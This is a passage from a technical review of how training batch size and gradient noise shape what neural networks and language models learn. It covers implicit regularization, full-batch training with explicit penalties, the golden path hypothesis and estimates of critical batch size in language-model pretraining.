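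Differences in the amount of training explained much of the disagreement among earlier studies. Larger batches did better when the number of updates was fixed, and smaller batches did better when the number of passes through the data was fixed. Shallue and colleagues trained on two simple image collections until accuracy had almost stopped improving, and the remaining differences between batch sizes were small enough to be due to chance. They found no evidence in their data that larger batches necessarily reduce accuracy on new examples.

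Shallue and colleagues' main measurement can miss some harm, though. Two batch sizes might both reach a target error even if one could have gone well below it. ResNet-50 on ImageNet was also an exception, because it could not reach the target of 25% error within the training budget at batches above 16,384. It succeeded once they added label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence in the correct label. Label smoothing lowered the error by up to one percentage point at large batch sizes and had no visible effect at small ones. One would expect this if small batches already provide some regularization that large batches lack.

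### Lower training loss and worse accuracy

In *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Smith, Elsen and De (2020) found a gap that better tuning and more updates did not remove. They trained a Wide-ResNet, a convolutional network with extra-wide layers, on CIFAR-10 for 9,765 updates per run. For each batch size, they searched a grid of learning rates, training 15 networks at each rate and averaging the best 12. They used ghost batch normalization, in groups of 64 images, at every batch size.

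The table shows the results at the learning rate with the best test accuracy. The last column compares the ratio of learning rate to batch size with the same ratio at a batch size of 2,048.

| Batch size | Passes through the data | Final training loss | Test accuracy | Learning rate / batch size, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 50 | 0.232 | 93.5% | 4 |
| 1,024 | 200 | 0.107 | 94.5% | 2 |
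| 2,048 | 400 | 0.058 | 94.9% | 1 |
| 4,096 | 800 | 0.025 | 94.7% | 1 |
| 8,192 | 1,600 | 0.017 | 94.6% | 1/8 |
| 16,384 | 3,200 | 0.019 | 92.5% | 1/2 |
| 32,768 | 6,400 | 0.039 | 89.9% | 1/4 |

When the batch size rose from 2,048 to 16,384, the training loss fell by two thirds, but the error rate on test images rose from 5.1% to 7.5%. Too few updates cannot explain the higher error rate, because all runs made the same number. A failure to fit the training data cannot explain it either, because the training loss was lower. The large-batch networks had not trained for too long, since shorter runs at 16,384 were no more accurate.

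The effect also appeared without batch normalization. With 156,250 updates, accuracy fell from 94.6% at a batch size of 128 to 93.0% at 2,048, while training loss was again lower at the larger batch size. Smith, Elsen and De also saw performance drop at very large batch sizes on CIFAR-100, in a small language model and in a network that compresses and reconstructs images of digits.

Smith, Elsen and De attribute the drop to the loss of gradient noise. A higher learning rate can compensate for a larger batch only up to the point where training becomes unstable, so beyond some batch size the noise has to fall. The last column of the table fits this account only loosely. At 8,192, the ratio was an eighth of its value at 2,048, and accuracy fell by 0.3 points. At 16,384, the ratio was half its value at 8,192, but accuracy fell by 2.4 points. Results at 16,384 also varied much more from run to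 run, so instability at high learning rates may have contributed. They limit their conclusions to the networks they trained and to one type of learning-rate schedule.

Another way to test the explanation is to put noise back without changing the batch size or the learning rate. Mori and Ueda (2020), in *Improved generalization by noise enhancement*, drew two independent batches at each step, with gradients g and g′, and updated the weights with

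α × g + (1 − α) × g′

The two coefficients add up to 1, so the average update is unchanged, but the variance of the noise is multiplied by α² + (1 − α)². With α = 10 this factor is 181, which gives a batch of 5,000 about as much noise as a batch of 28. On CIFAR-10, this setting reached 88.26% accuracy, against 88.05% for the best ordinary batch size, 100. The difference is within the variation between runs, so with the added noise a batch of 5,000 can match a batch of 100 at the same learning rate. However, Mori and Ueda trained until the loss fell below a threshold, and added noise delayed that point, so the noisier runs also made more updates.

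### How batch updates act as a penalty

In *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021) proposed that training with batches pushes the weights in a consistent direction. This happens because each update moves the weights in a straight line, although the gradient would change along the way. The mechanism differs from the usual picture of noise, in which random jolts knock the weights out of narrow valleys.

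For comparison, imagine weights that slide downhill continuously and always follow the current gradient G of the overall loss L. After a short time t they have moved by about −tG, and the gradient has changed to about G − tHG, where the matrix H describes the curvature of the loss. Adding up the movement over a time η gives

continuous movement = −ηG + (η²/2)HG

An update of gradient descent with learning rate η uses the starting gradient throughout and moves the weights by −ηG. It differs from the continuous path by −(η²/2)HG. The vector HG is half the gradient of |G|², the squared length of G, so this difference equals −(η²/4) times the gradient of |G|². It is the extra movement that the weights would make in time η if the loss contained an additional term (η/4)|G|². Gradient descent on L therefore approximately follows the continuous path for

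L + (η/4)|G|²

The same argument works for SGD over one full pass through the data. Let the m batches in the pass have gradients g₁ to g_m at the starting point, with average G. By the time the second batch is used, the first update has moved the weights by −ηg₁. The second gradient has therefore changed from g₂ to about g₂ − ηH₂g₁, where H₂ is the curvature of the second batch's loss. Every later gradient changes in the same way through all the updates before it, so the total movement is

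−η × (sum of all g_j) + η² × (sum of H_j g_k over all pairs in which batch k comes before batch j)

Now average over every order in which the batches could come. Batch k comes before batch j in half of the orders, so the second sum becomes half the sum over all pairs of different batches. If we also counted each batch paired with itself, the sum over pairs would be m²HG. The average movement is therefore

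−mηG + (η²/2) × (m²HG − sum of H_j g_j)

The continuous path covers −mηG + (m²η²/2)HG in the same time, mη. Subtracting it leaves −(η²/2) × (sum of H_j g_j), which is −(η²/4) times the gradient of the sum of all |g_j|². Dividing by the time mη turns this sum into an average. On average, then, SGD approximately follows the continuous path for

L + (η/4) × (average of |g_j|² over the batches)

This extra term is the implicit regularizer.

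To see how the regularizer depends on the batch size B, write each batch gradient as G plus its own deviation from G. The deviations average to zero, so the average of |g_j|² is |G|² plus the average squared deviation. The latter is the total variance of the gradient noise. For batches drawn without replacement from D examples, it is very nearly (1/B − 1/D) × tr(Σ), where tr(Σ) is the total variance of single-example gradients. The penalty is therefore

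(η/4)|G|² + (η/4)(1/B − 1/D) × tr(Σ)

The |G|² term does not depend on the batch size, so it applies even to full-batch training. The tr(Σ) term shrinks roughly as 1/B and vanishes when the batch is the whole dataset. It favours weights at which the training examples give updates in similar directions. When B is much smaller than D, this term depends on the learning rate and batch size only through η/B, as the linear scaling rule requires.

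The two-weight network from the previous section, whose loss is zero wherever w1 × w2 = 1, illustrates the penalty's effect. Suppose the targets vary around 1 with variance v. G is zero at every point where w1 × w2 = 1, so full-batch training does not push the weights towards any one of them. But an example whose target differs from 1 by e has a gradient with squared length e²(w1² + w2²), so tr(Σ) equals v × (w1² + w2²). This is 2v at the flat point (1, 1) and about 100v at the sharp point (10, 0.1). The penalty therefore pushes the weights towards the flat point, at a rate proportional to η²v/B per update, which matches the drift calculated earlier.

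The derivation assumes that the learning rate times the number of updates per pass is small, which Smith, Dherin and colleagues call an extreme approximation. In their main experiment, which used CIFAR-10 and batches of 32, a pass took about 1,560 updates and the best learning rate was 1/64, so the product was about 24. The formula therefore needs experimental support before one can rely on it at practical learning rates.

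They tested it by adding the penalty to the loss explicitly and training at a learning rate of 1/512, where the implicit version is weak, and test accuracy rose markedly. The best strength for the explicit penalty was 1/64, the same as the best learning rate without it, as the formula predicts. Without the explicit penalty, the learning rate that gave the best test accuracy was 16 times the one that fitted the training data best, but the two rates were equal once the penalty was added. Most of the gain in test accuracy from a high learning rate therefore seems to have come from the implicit penalty.

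Another experiment separated the effect of the penalty from that of random scatter. Instead of one update per batch, Smith, Dherin and colleagues made n smaller updates on the same batch, each with 1/n of the learning rate. To a first approximation, this leaves the average movement and the scatter unchanged but makes the penalty n times weaker. If the scatter were responsible for the benefit, accuracy should have been about the same for every n. With the learning rate tuned for each n, accuracy fell from 93.5% for n = 1 to 88.8% for n = 16, even though the n = 16 network made 16 times as many updates. In this network, neither random scatter nor the number of updates can account for the accuracy of small-batch training.

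### Training on the whole dataset at every step

If mini-batches help by acting as a penalty, training without gradient noise should work just as well when that penalty is added to the loss. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, using the 18-layer network ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They computed every update from all 50,000 training images. For batch normalization and the penalty, they divided the images into blocks that stayed the same throughout training.

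Full-batch training was unstable at first, so they raised the learning rate slowly and clipped the gradient, shortening it whenever its length exceeded a limit. The table shows how accuracy on held-out images changed with these adjustments and the penalty.

| Training method | Peak learning rate | Updates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 0.1 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 0.1 | 300 | 75.42% |
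| Full batch, longer training | 0.4 | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Longer training and clipping | 0.4 | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Longer training and clipping | 0.8 | 3,000 | 93.75% |
| Clipping and penalty, blocks of 128 | 0.4 | 3,000 | 94.70% |
| Clipping and penalty, blocks of 128 | 0.8 | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Clipping and penalty, blocks of 32 | 0.8 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Longer training and clipping closed about 18 of the 20 percentage points between SGD and the initial full-batch run, so most of the original gap was an optimization problem. By then the full-batch network fitted the training images about as well as the SGD network did, but it still misclassified about 6% of new images, compared with about 4% for SGD. The penalty closed this remaining gap. At a learning rate of 0.8, it raised accuracy from 93.75% to 95.54% with blocks of 128 and to 95.68% with blocks of 32.

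The penalty seems to replace something SGD already has, because adding it to ordinary SGD raised accuracy only from 95.70% to 95.81%. The experiment also weakens the explanation that large-batch networks do worse because they make too few updates. Hoffer and colleagues had closed the gap by giving large batches as many updates as small ones, but here training with 3,000 updates matched the accuracy of training with 117,000.

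These runs were still partly random because the network saw randomly cropped and mirrored images. Geiping and colleagues removed this randomness by preparing ten versions of each image in advance and using all 500,000 at every update, so nothing in the full-batch run depended on chance after the random starting weights were set. Full-batch training with clipping and the penalty reached 95.11%, compared with 95.20% for SGD on the same images.

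With nearly the same settings, the method also matched or exceeded SGD on three larger networks and came within about half a point on a fourth. It is impractical for training because it needs ten times as many passes through the data as SGD, plus extra computation for the penalty. All of these results are for CIFAR-10.

### Which penalties close the gap

Novack, Kaur and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the Mechanisms Behind Implicit Regularization in SGD*, extended the comparison to four image collections: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They trained ResNet-18 with batches of 128 and 5,120 images, and tuned the learning rate and the strength of each penalty separately. They computed the penalties on blocks of 128 images within each large batch.

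One penalty was the squared length of the gradient, as in the derivation above. A variant, the Fisher trace, computes the gradient with labels drawn at random from the network's own predictions instead of the true labels. A gradient combines the error at each output with the Jacobian, which is the sensitivity of the network's outputs to its weights. Two other penalties used only the Jacobian, with the outputs weighted equally in one and at random in the other.

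| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch 128 | 92.33% | 71.01% | 39.64% | 93.69% |
| Batch 5,120, no penalty | 90.00% | 66.45% | 27.71% | 90.37% |
| Gradient length | 91.98% | 70.22% | 37.78% | 92.77% |
| Fisher trace | 91.79% | 71.19% | 40.25% | 93.72% |
| Jacobian, equal weights | 90.41% | 65.95% | 22.86% | 91.76% |
| Jacobian, random weights | 90.46% | 66.41% | 26.07% | 92.08% |

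Penalizing the Fisher trace closed the whole gap on three datasets and most of it on CIFAR-10. The gradient penalty closed between 72% and 85% of the gap. The Jacobian penalties closed at most about half of it, on SVHN, and widened it on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Making the network less sensitive to its weights is therefore not enough to close the gap. The penalty apparently has to concentrate on the examples and classes where the network's predictions are still uncertain or wrong.

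Block size also mattered. With blocks of 2,560 images on CIFAR-100, the gradient penalty gave 64.23% and the Fisher trace 65.44%, both below the result without a penalty. This agrees with the derivation, in which the part of the penalty that reflects differences between examples shrinks as the blocks grow. The agreement is incomplete, because the Fisher trace still reached 37.71% on Tiny-ImageNet with the larger blocks.

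Novack and colleagues also found that methods that succeed on CIFAR-10 often don't carry over to other image collections. When they rescaled each large-batch gradient to the length of a small-batch gradient, ResNet-18 nearly matched small-batch accuracy on CIFAR-10 (92.16% against 92.33%) but not on CIFAR-100 (68.4% against 71.21%). A published method of adding noise that had beaten small-batch SGD on CIFAR-10 reached at most 67.54% on CIFAR-100. The full-batch result of Geiping and colleagues was also on CIFAR-10, so it may not carry over either. The gradient and Fisher penalties helped on the other three collections, but those runs used batches of 5,120, which still leave some noise.

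The image classifiers in these experiments saw each training image many times, from 90 passes on ImageNet to thousands on CIFAR-10. Such a network can fit every training image, including its accidental details, so a bias toward some of the equally good fits can affect accuracy on new images. Small batches introduced such a bias, and an explicit penalty could replace it. A network trained with the penalty may still rely on different features from one trained with small batches, even if their accuracy matches. It is also unclear whether this bias matters for a language model that sees most of its training text only once and so has little opportunity to memorize it.

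## Whether noise changes the function learned in a single pass over the data

Language models are mostly trained in a single pass over the data, also called online learning, where every batch is a fresh sample. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2024) tested whether gradient noise still leads to better solutions in this setting in *Beyond Implicit Bias*.

### Fresh data and repeated data

They trained three networks on fresh data, and then trained the same networks on a small subset that each network saw many times.

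| Network | Fresh data | Repeated data |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, an image classifier | CIFAR-5m, 5 million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10 | 50,000 of these images |
| ConvNeXt-T, an image classifier | ImageNet, ten passes with randomly altered images | 128,000 of these images |
| GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million weights | C4, a large collection of web text | About 100 million tokens |

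ImageNet is too small for a realistic single pass, so the ten passes only imitate one.

Vyas and colleagues compared batch sizes at equal numbers of updates. This gives large batches more data, but it suits a test of noise because, with SGD and a fixed learning rate, the average update is the same at any batch size and only the random part differs. If noise leads to better solutions, the small-batch run should eventually reach a lower loss even though it has seen less data.

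With repeated data, large batches often lowered the loss on new examples faster at first but then levelled off, and the small-batch runs overtook them. With fresh data, large batches had the lower loss throughout training in all three networks.

The reversal appears only when runs are compared by number of updates. When Vyas and colleagues plotted the CIFAR-5m results by number of examples seen, larger batches did worse with both fresh and repeated data. Small batches therefore still make better use of limited data in a single pass. Their advantage is that each update uses fewer examples, and the noise itself brings no benefit.

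Vyas and colleagues argue that this result was not inevitable, even though a model that never sees an example twice has nothing to overfit. Other forms of regularization can still help in a single pass. On CIFAR-5m, for example, a small amount of weight decay lowered the loss on new images. An implicit preference created by noise could have helped in the same way.

### The golden path hypothesis

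Large batches could do better than small ones on fresh data for two reasons. Noise might lead training to a different and worse solution, which Vyas and colleagues call a "fork in the road". Or noisy and noise-free training might follow nearly the same path, with noise only scattering the weights around it. They call this the golden path hypothesis.

A loss with a single weight w shows what the hypothesis means. Let the loss be hw²/2, and let the batch gradient be hw plus noise of variance σ²/B. With learning rate η, each update gives

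new w = (1 − ηh) × w − η × noise

The noise averages to zero, so the average of w shrinks by the same factor at every batch size. The variance V of w around that average follows

new V = (1 − ηh)² × V + η²σ²/B

V settles at a level proportional to 1/B and adds hV/2 to the average loss. If the batch becomes eight times as large during training, V falls to an eighth of its old level. With ηh = 0.1, the gap between V and its new level shrinks by 19% per update, so 99% of it is gone after 22 updates. The small-batch run then has almost the same average loss as a run that used the large batch from the start.

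Vyas and colleagues prove that noise leaves the average path unchanged for quadratic losses with any number of weights. However, a quadratic loss has only one valley, so training cannot end up in the wrong one. Neural network losses have many valleys, and they acknowledge simple examples in which noise helps the weights escape a sharp minimum. Whether realistic training behaves like the quadratic case is an empirical question.

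### Switching the batch size during training

In the first test, Vyas and colleagues trained GPT-2-small with batches of 64 sequences for 2,880 updates, 60% of the run, and then switched to 512 without changing the learning rate. The loss dropped sharply, then followed nearly the same curve as that of a model trained with batches of 512 from the start, but lagged by some number of updates. At the switch, the small-batch model had seen an eighth as much text as the large-batch model.

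The reverse switch, from a batch size of 512 to 64, made the loss jump. The loss then followed the small-batch curve, again with a lag. Switching at other points in training gave similar results, as did increasing the batch size for ResNet-18 and ConvNeXt-T.

The lag differs from the quadratic example, where noise does not slow average progress. The optimizer may explain the difference. GPT-2-small was trained with Adam, which makes slower progress at a fixed learning rate when gradients are noisier. ResNet-18 was trained with SGD, and in one of its switching experiments the curves matched without a shift.

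In an earlier version of the paper, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) also reduced the noise by lowering the learning rate, with the same result. This makes the finding more relevant to practice, since developers commonly lower the learning rate towards the end of training.

### Comparing predictions one example at a time

Two models can have the same loss and make different mistakes. In the second test, Vyas and colleagues therefore compared the models' predicted probabilities on each test example, using the total variation distance. If two models assign probabilities p_i and q_i to the possible answers, the distance is

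TV = ½ × (sum of |p_i − q_i|)

For example, if one model assigns three answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and another assigns them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the distance is 0.1. The distance is 0 when the predictions are identical and 1 when the models put all their probability on different answers.

Two models with identical settings also make somewhat different predictions if they start from different random weights. Vyas and colleagues used the distance between two such large-batch models as their baseline. They compared it with the distance between a large-batch model and one that had switched from a small batch to the large one, measured when both had the same loss. They switched ResNet-18 from a batch size of 32 to 512 after 1,500 of 12,000 updates, and GPT-2-small from 64 to 512.

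Soon after the switch, the distance was almost the same as the baseline. Vyas and colleagues plot the distances as curves, without giving a summary number, and call the distance and the baseline "virtually identical". Models that kept the small batch throughout stayed further from the large-batch model, even at the same loss. For ResNet-18, the result also held when all runs started from the same weights, which rules out different initial weights as a source of disagreement.

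This is good evidence that noise does not lead the model to learn a very different function, since a model that had learned one should stay further away than the baseline. It is weaker evidence that the models behave alike in every respect, because the GPT-2-small comparison averaged over 32,000 samples of ordinary web text. If a small-batch phase changed a model's response to a kind of request that appears in one sample in 10,000, the test would include about three such samples, and even complete disagreement on them would change the average by only 0.0001.

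The distance can also miss a consistent change in behaviour. Suppose that on one input, half of all large-batch models answer A and half answer B. Two of them picked at random disagree half of the time. If every model with a small-batch phase answers A, each one also disagrees with a random large-batch model half of the time. The distance then equals the baseline, even though the share of models answering A has risen from 50% to 100%. To detect such a change, an experimenter would have to choose inputs in advance and measure how often each group gives each answer.

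### Larger models

GPT-2-small is tiny by 2026 standards, and the large batch in that experiment held only about 1 million tokens. Wang, Li and colleagues (*Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching*, 2026) repeated the switching experiment at a much larger scale. Their largest model had 1.1 billion weights and trained on about 1 trillion tokens. They doubled its batch from 1,024 to 2,048 sequences (about 8 million to 17 million tokens at the maximum sequence length) after 300 billion tokens in one run and after 600 billion in another. Both times, the loss quickly joined the loss curve of a run that had used the larger batch throughout. The same thing happened in a model with 1 billion weights after each step of a schedule that raised the batch from 640 sequences to 1,280, then 1,920, then 2,560.

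Their explanation extends the single-weight example to linear regression with many features, some easier to learn than others. With a constant learning rate, the loss above its minimum is roughly

t^(−s) + ησ² × ∫ K(t − τ)/b(τ) dτ

Here t is training time, measured as the number of updates times the learning rate, and b(τ) is the batch size at time τ. The first term is what noise-free training would leave unlearned, and s is smaller for harder tasks. The second term adds up the noise from every earlier moment, weighted by how much of it remains. The weight K(t) falls as (t + 1)^−(2 − 1/β), where β describes how quickly the features decrease in strength.

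After a switch to a larger batch, the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to δ^−(1 − 1/β), where δ is the time since the switch. For β = 2, the gap falls to a tenth when δ grows a hundredfold. It shrinks more slowly than in the single-weight example because the effect of earlier noise fades slowly in directions with little curvature. For hard tasks, the gap still shrinks faster than the rest of the loss. As in the quadratic example, the regression problem has no separate valleys, so a fork is impossible. The close match between this theory and the language-model curves therefore supports the golden path hypothesis.

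*Scaling and Transferability of Annealing Strategies in Large Language Model Training* (2025) gives further support. Loss curves plotted by update were nearly identical for batch sizes above about 2.4 million tokens in a model with 500 million weights, and above about 3 million tokens in a model with 700 million. We would expect this if training at those batch sizes already followed a nearly noise-free path.

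These larger experiments measured only loss, so they support the first part of the hypothesis, about loss curves, but don't show whether the models' predictions also match. The theory is also unsettled. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) reports that noisy and noise-free training learn the same features in the same order in networks whose layers only multiply by weights, but it leaves the question of when the golden path hypothesis holds to future work.

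### Equal pretraining loss and different downstream accuracy

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, found that two language models with matching predictions can still differ in how useful they are. They trained models to fill in hidden words, then adapted them to other, "downstream" tasks. In some experiments they trained only a new output layer on top of the model's internal representations, and in others they trained the whole model further.

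Some of their training text came from artificial grammars, for which they could calculate the correct probability of every word. They built a "lookup table" that used these probabilities as its internal representation, which gave it the lowest pretraining loss any model can have. Yet on one downstream task it reached 71.2% accuracy, while an ordinary model with 235 million weights and a slightly higher pretraining loss reached 89.9%. The two models' predictions on pretraining text would be almost the same, so the distance between them, as Vyas and colleagues measured it, would be very small.

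Liu and colleagues produced models with equal loss by continuing training after the loss had levelled off, changing the training method, or changing the size of the model. They measured flatness by tr(H), the sum of the curvatures of the loss in all directions. A lower value means a flatter solution. The table shows the effect of changing the training method.

| Pretraining data and method | Pretraining loss | Downstream accuracy | tr(H) |
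|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial grammar, standard training | 3.204 | 55.7% | 8.01 |
| Artificial grammar, adversarial training | 3.206 | 50.2% | 19.34 |
| Books, with dropout and weight decay | 1.85 | 62.9% | 24.55 |
| Books, without either | 1.85 | 60.2% | 34.91 |
| Books, without either but with a sharpness penalty | 1.89 | 62.5% | 22.15 |

Flatter models did better within each dataset, with a small exception between the first and last rows for books. Larger models were also flatter and more accurate at similar loss. On the artificial grammar, the trace of the Hessian, tr(H), which is lower for flatter models, fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as the models grew, while downstream accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%.

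None of the three manipulations varied the batch size. Changing the model's size is not directly relevant to the effects of batch size. Changing the training method is little more relevant, because the adversarial method deliberately damages downstream performance, and dropout and weight decay regularize the model in ways that do not depend on batch noise. Continued training is the most relevant, because Liu and colleagues attribute its effect to a slow drift caused by gradient noise.

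The drift is possible because text is unpredictable. Even a perfect language model cannot predict every hidden word with certainty, so single examples still produce nonzero gradients when the average gradient is zero. Liu and colleagues show that when a model's probabilities are correct, the covariance Σ of these gradients equals the curvature matrix H. This can be checked for a coin toss, where a weight w sets the probability of heads to p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). The gradient is p − 1 after heads and p after tails. When p is correct, the variance of the gradient is p(1 − p), which is also the second derivative of the loss.

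Among solutions with the lowest possible loss, SGD therefore moves towards smaller tr(H). For a small learning rate η, the average drift is

drift per update = −(η²/4B) × (gradient of tr(H) along these solutions)

When Σ equals H, this agrees with the batch-dependent part of the implicit regularizer from the previous section. With the same learning rate, a batch eight times as large makes the drift eight times weaker per update and 64 times weaker per example. Under the linear scaling rule, the drift per example stays the same.

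In the continued-training experiments with SGD, tr(H) kept falling after the loss had levelled off, and downstream accuracy rose by 1.6 and 4.0 percentage points on two artificial datasets. This fits the theory, but a direct test would repeat the runs at several batch sizes and check whether the drift slows as predicted.

Both sets of findings can be correct, because Vyas and colleagues compared models' outputs on familiar data, while Liu and colleagues compared how useful the models' internal representations were for new tasks. The drift is also much slower than ordinary progress in lowering the loss, taking on the order of 1/η² updates rather than 1/η. At a learning rate η of 0.001, the drift takes millions of updates and ordinary progress takes thousands. The GPT-2-small run implied by the switching schedule lasted 4,800 updates, probably too few for such a drift to show. The theory also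 applies once a model reaches the lowest possible loss, and a typical language model stops training well before that.

### How the optimizer affects the solution

The golden path hypothesis concerns noise under a given optimizer, and the path could still depend on the optimizer. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues argue that it does in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025). In one of their examples, small networks learned handwritten digits two at a time, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. A network trained with Adam was accurate only on the last pair. A network trained with Shampoo, an optimizer that accounts for how a change in one weight affects the gradients of others, also retained some accuracy on earlier pairs. Lowering Adam's learning rate did not remove the difference.

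Pascanu and colleagues attribute this to more compact representations, which leave less overlap between what the network learns for different digits. They use their examples to illustrate a position, and the networks were far smaller than language models. Their data also changed during training, whereas Vyas and colleagues used a steady stream. But the example shows how two optimizers can produce models that differ in what they forget.

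Adam's average update depends on the noise, so the effects of noise and the optimizer can't be fully separated. Suppose two weights have average gradients of 1 and 0.1 and equally large noise. When noise dominates, Adam divides both gradients by about the same number, so the first weight moves ten times as fast as the second. Without noise, Adam divides each gradient by its own size, so both weights move equally fast. A much larger batch can therefore change the average direction of training as well as the scatter around it. The GPT-2-small experiments used Adam and still passed both tests, so the effect on their average predictions was apparently small.

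Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, looked for such differences inside small networks trained on artificial tasks. When they compared runs at the same training loss, the effect of the learning rate largely disappeared, but batch size still changed how training distributed updates across the network. They also found that on CIFAR-100, having the optimizer rescale each gradient more strongly by its past size lowered the loss on most images but could raise it on the hardest ones. That result concerns the optimizer rather than batch size, but it is an example of typical performance improving while rare cases get worse.

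Batch size also limits which optimizers work well. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) reports that plain SGD can compete with Adam on GPT-2-scale language models if the batches are small and the developer carefully tunes momentum and gradient clipping. A developer who moves to much larger batches may therefore also have to change the optimizer, which could change what the model learns even if the reduced noise does not.

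## How large a batch language-model pretraining tolerates

A language model trained far above the critical batch size may differ from a small-batch model simply because it has learned less from the same text. We therefore need to know roughly what the critical size is to interpret a comparison between batch sizes.

### Measuring the critical size by branching

Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured it for two open language models, OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B, which have about 1 billion and 7 billion weights. Both the training data and saved copies of the weights from many points in training (checkpoints) are public, so Merrill and colleagues could resume training from a checkpoint with a different batch size. Their method has four steps:

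1. Take a checkpoint from a run with batch size B and learning rate η.
2. Start several branches from it. Each uses a batch size of k × B, with a different k, and a learning rate of √k × η, following the square-root rule for Adam.
3. Train every branch on 2 billion tokens and record its smoothed loss.
4. Find the largest batch size whose loss is at most 0.01 above that of every smaller batch. This is the critical batch size at that checkpoint.

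The loss jumps when the batch size changes because Adam's running averages still reflect the old batches. Each branch trains for 2 billion tokens to give the loss time to recover. The method assumes that a branch that has caught up by then will not fall behind later. It takes little compute, since each branch uses 0.05% as many tokens as the original OLMo 1B run, which used 4 trillion.

The critical batch size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and then levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or about 17 million tokens. Merrill and colleagues judged that OLMo 1B's critical batch size had reached half that level by 168 billion tokens of training and the full level by 503 billion. The larger model followed a similar curve.

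### Batch-size warmup

A batch of 17 million tokens is therefore efficient late in training but wasteful at the beginning. Merrill and colleagues address this with batch-size warmup, starting with a small batch and doubling it whenever the critical size has grown enough. They increase the learning rate by a factor of √2 at each doubling.

The experiment compared three batch-size schedules for training OLMo 1B from scratch. Each run used 608 billion tokens for pretraining and another 50 billion for mid-training, during which the learning rate fell to zero. The small-batch run used 1,024 documents per batch (about 4 million tokens) throughout, and the large-batch run used 4,096. The warmup run used 1,024 documents for the first 168 billion tokens, 2,048 until 503 billion, and 4,096 after that.

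The small-batch run made about 157,000 updates. The warmup run made about 89,000, or 43% fewer, with about 40,000 at each of its first two batch sizes and about 9,000 at the third.

| Schedule | Updates saved | Loss after pretraining | Loss after mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small batch | 0% | 2.6057 | 2.5486 |
| Warmup | 43% | 2.5891 | 2.5433 |
| Large batch | 75% | 2.5962 | 2.5506 |

Warmup gave the lowest loss both before and after mid-training, but its lead over the small batch shrank from 0.017 to 0.005. Under the golden path hypothesis, this gap should shrink because the extra noise from small batches raises the loss only until the learning rate falls.

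The large-batch run started far above the critical size, yet its final loss was only 0.002 higher than the small-batch run's. Merrill and colleagues report one run per schedule, so differences this small could be due to chance. The clearest result is that a fourfold difference in batch size hardly changed the final loss. The experiment provides less evidence about long training with a batch size of 17 million tokens, since the warmup run used that size for less than a quarter of its data.

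### How the critical size grows with data

Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, asked whether larger models or longer training runs allow larger batches. They trained language models with 85 million to 1.2 billion weights, and counted the updates each needed to reach a target loss at different batch sizes. They fitted the counts with

updates = a + b/B

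where B is the number of sequences in a batch, each 512 tokens long. Multiplying by B gives the data needed, aB + b. They defined the critical size as the batch that needs 20% more data than a batch of 256 sequences, which is small enough to waste almost nothing. Setting aB + b equal to 1.2 × (256a + b) gives

critical size = b/(5a) + 1.2 × 256

For the largest model, a was 3,897 and b was 43.4 million, so the critical batch size was about 2,530 sequences, or 1.3 million tokens. Under the older definition, which allows twice the minimum data, the critical batch size is b/a, or 5.7 million tokens for the same model.

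Zhang and colleagues then varied the model size and the amount of data separately. With the data fixed at 3.07 billion tokens, the critical batch size grew only as the 0.087th power of the number of weights, so a model with 14 times as many weights tolerated a batch only about 26% larger. With the model fixed at 302 million weights, adding data raised the critical batch size about as much as scaling up the model and the data together. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) also found that the critical batch size follows a power law in the amount of data and does not depend on model size.

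Zhang and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation based on linear regression with SGD. Suppose the strength of the i-th feature falls as i^(−a) and its contribution to the target falls as i^(−b), where a and b are new constants unrelated to the fit above. With D training examples, the loss above its minimum is roughly

x^(−(b−1)/a) + x^(1/a)/D

x is the learning rate times the number of updates. The first term is what the model has not yet learned, and the second is the error from noise in the examples. For b between a and 2a + 1, the two terms balance when x = D^(a/b). Training makes D/B updates and becomes unstable if the learning rate exceeds a fixed limit. The largest batch size that allows the best x is therefore proportional to D^(1−a/b). If a = 2 and b = 4, this batch size grows as the square root of D.

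In suitably scaled networks, training approaches a fixed path as the layers get wider, so beyond some width, making the model larger this way should not change the critical batch size.

### Extrapolating to trillions of tokens

The law that Zhang and colleagues fitted to their measurements is

B* = 22.91 × D^0.47

Their forecasts fit this formula if D is in millions of tokens (the caption says billions) and B* is in sequences of 512 tokens. For 100 billion training tokens, they forecast a critical batch size of 4,973 sequences, or about 2.5 million tokens. Training on 10 trillion tokens, a hundred times as much data, multiplies this by 100^0.47, or about 8.7, which gives a critical batch size of about 22 million tokens.

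*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) applies the same formula with both quantities in tokens. Read this way, the formula gives 3.4 million and 30 million tokens, about a third higher.

Both forecasts extrapolate from runs of at most about 25 billion tokens, the first to four times that length and the second to 400 times. Zhang and colleagues also fitted laws for overheads of 10% and 50%, which give batch sizes of about 24 million and 19 million at 10 trillion tokens. The largest batch allowed by a 50% overhead cannot be smaller than the largest allowed by 10%, so the fits are not precise this far beyond the data.

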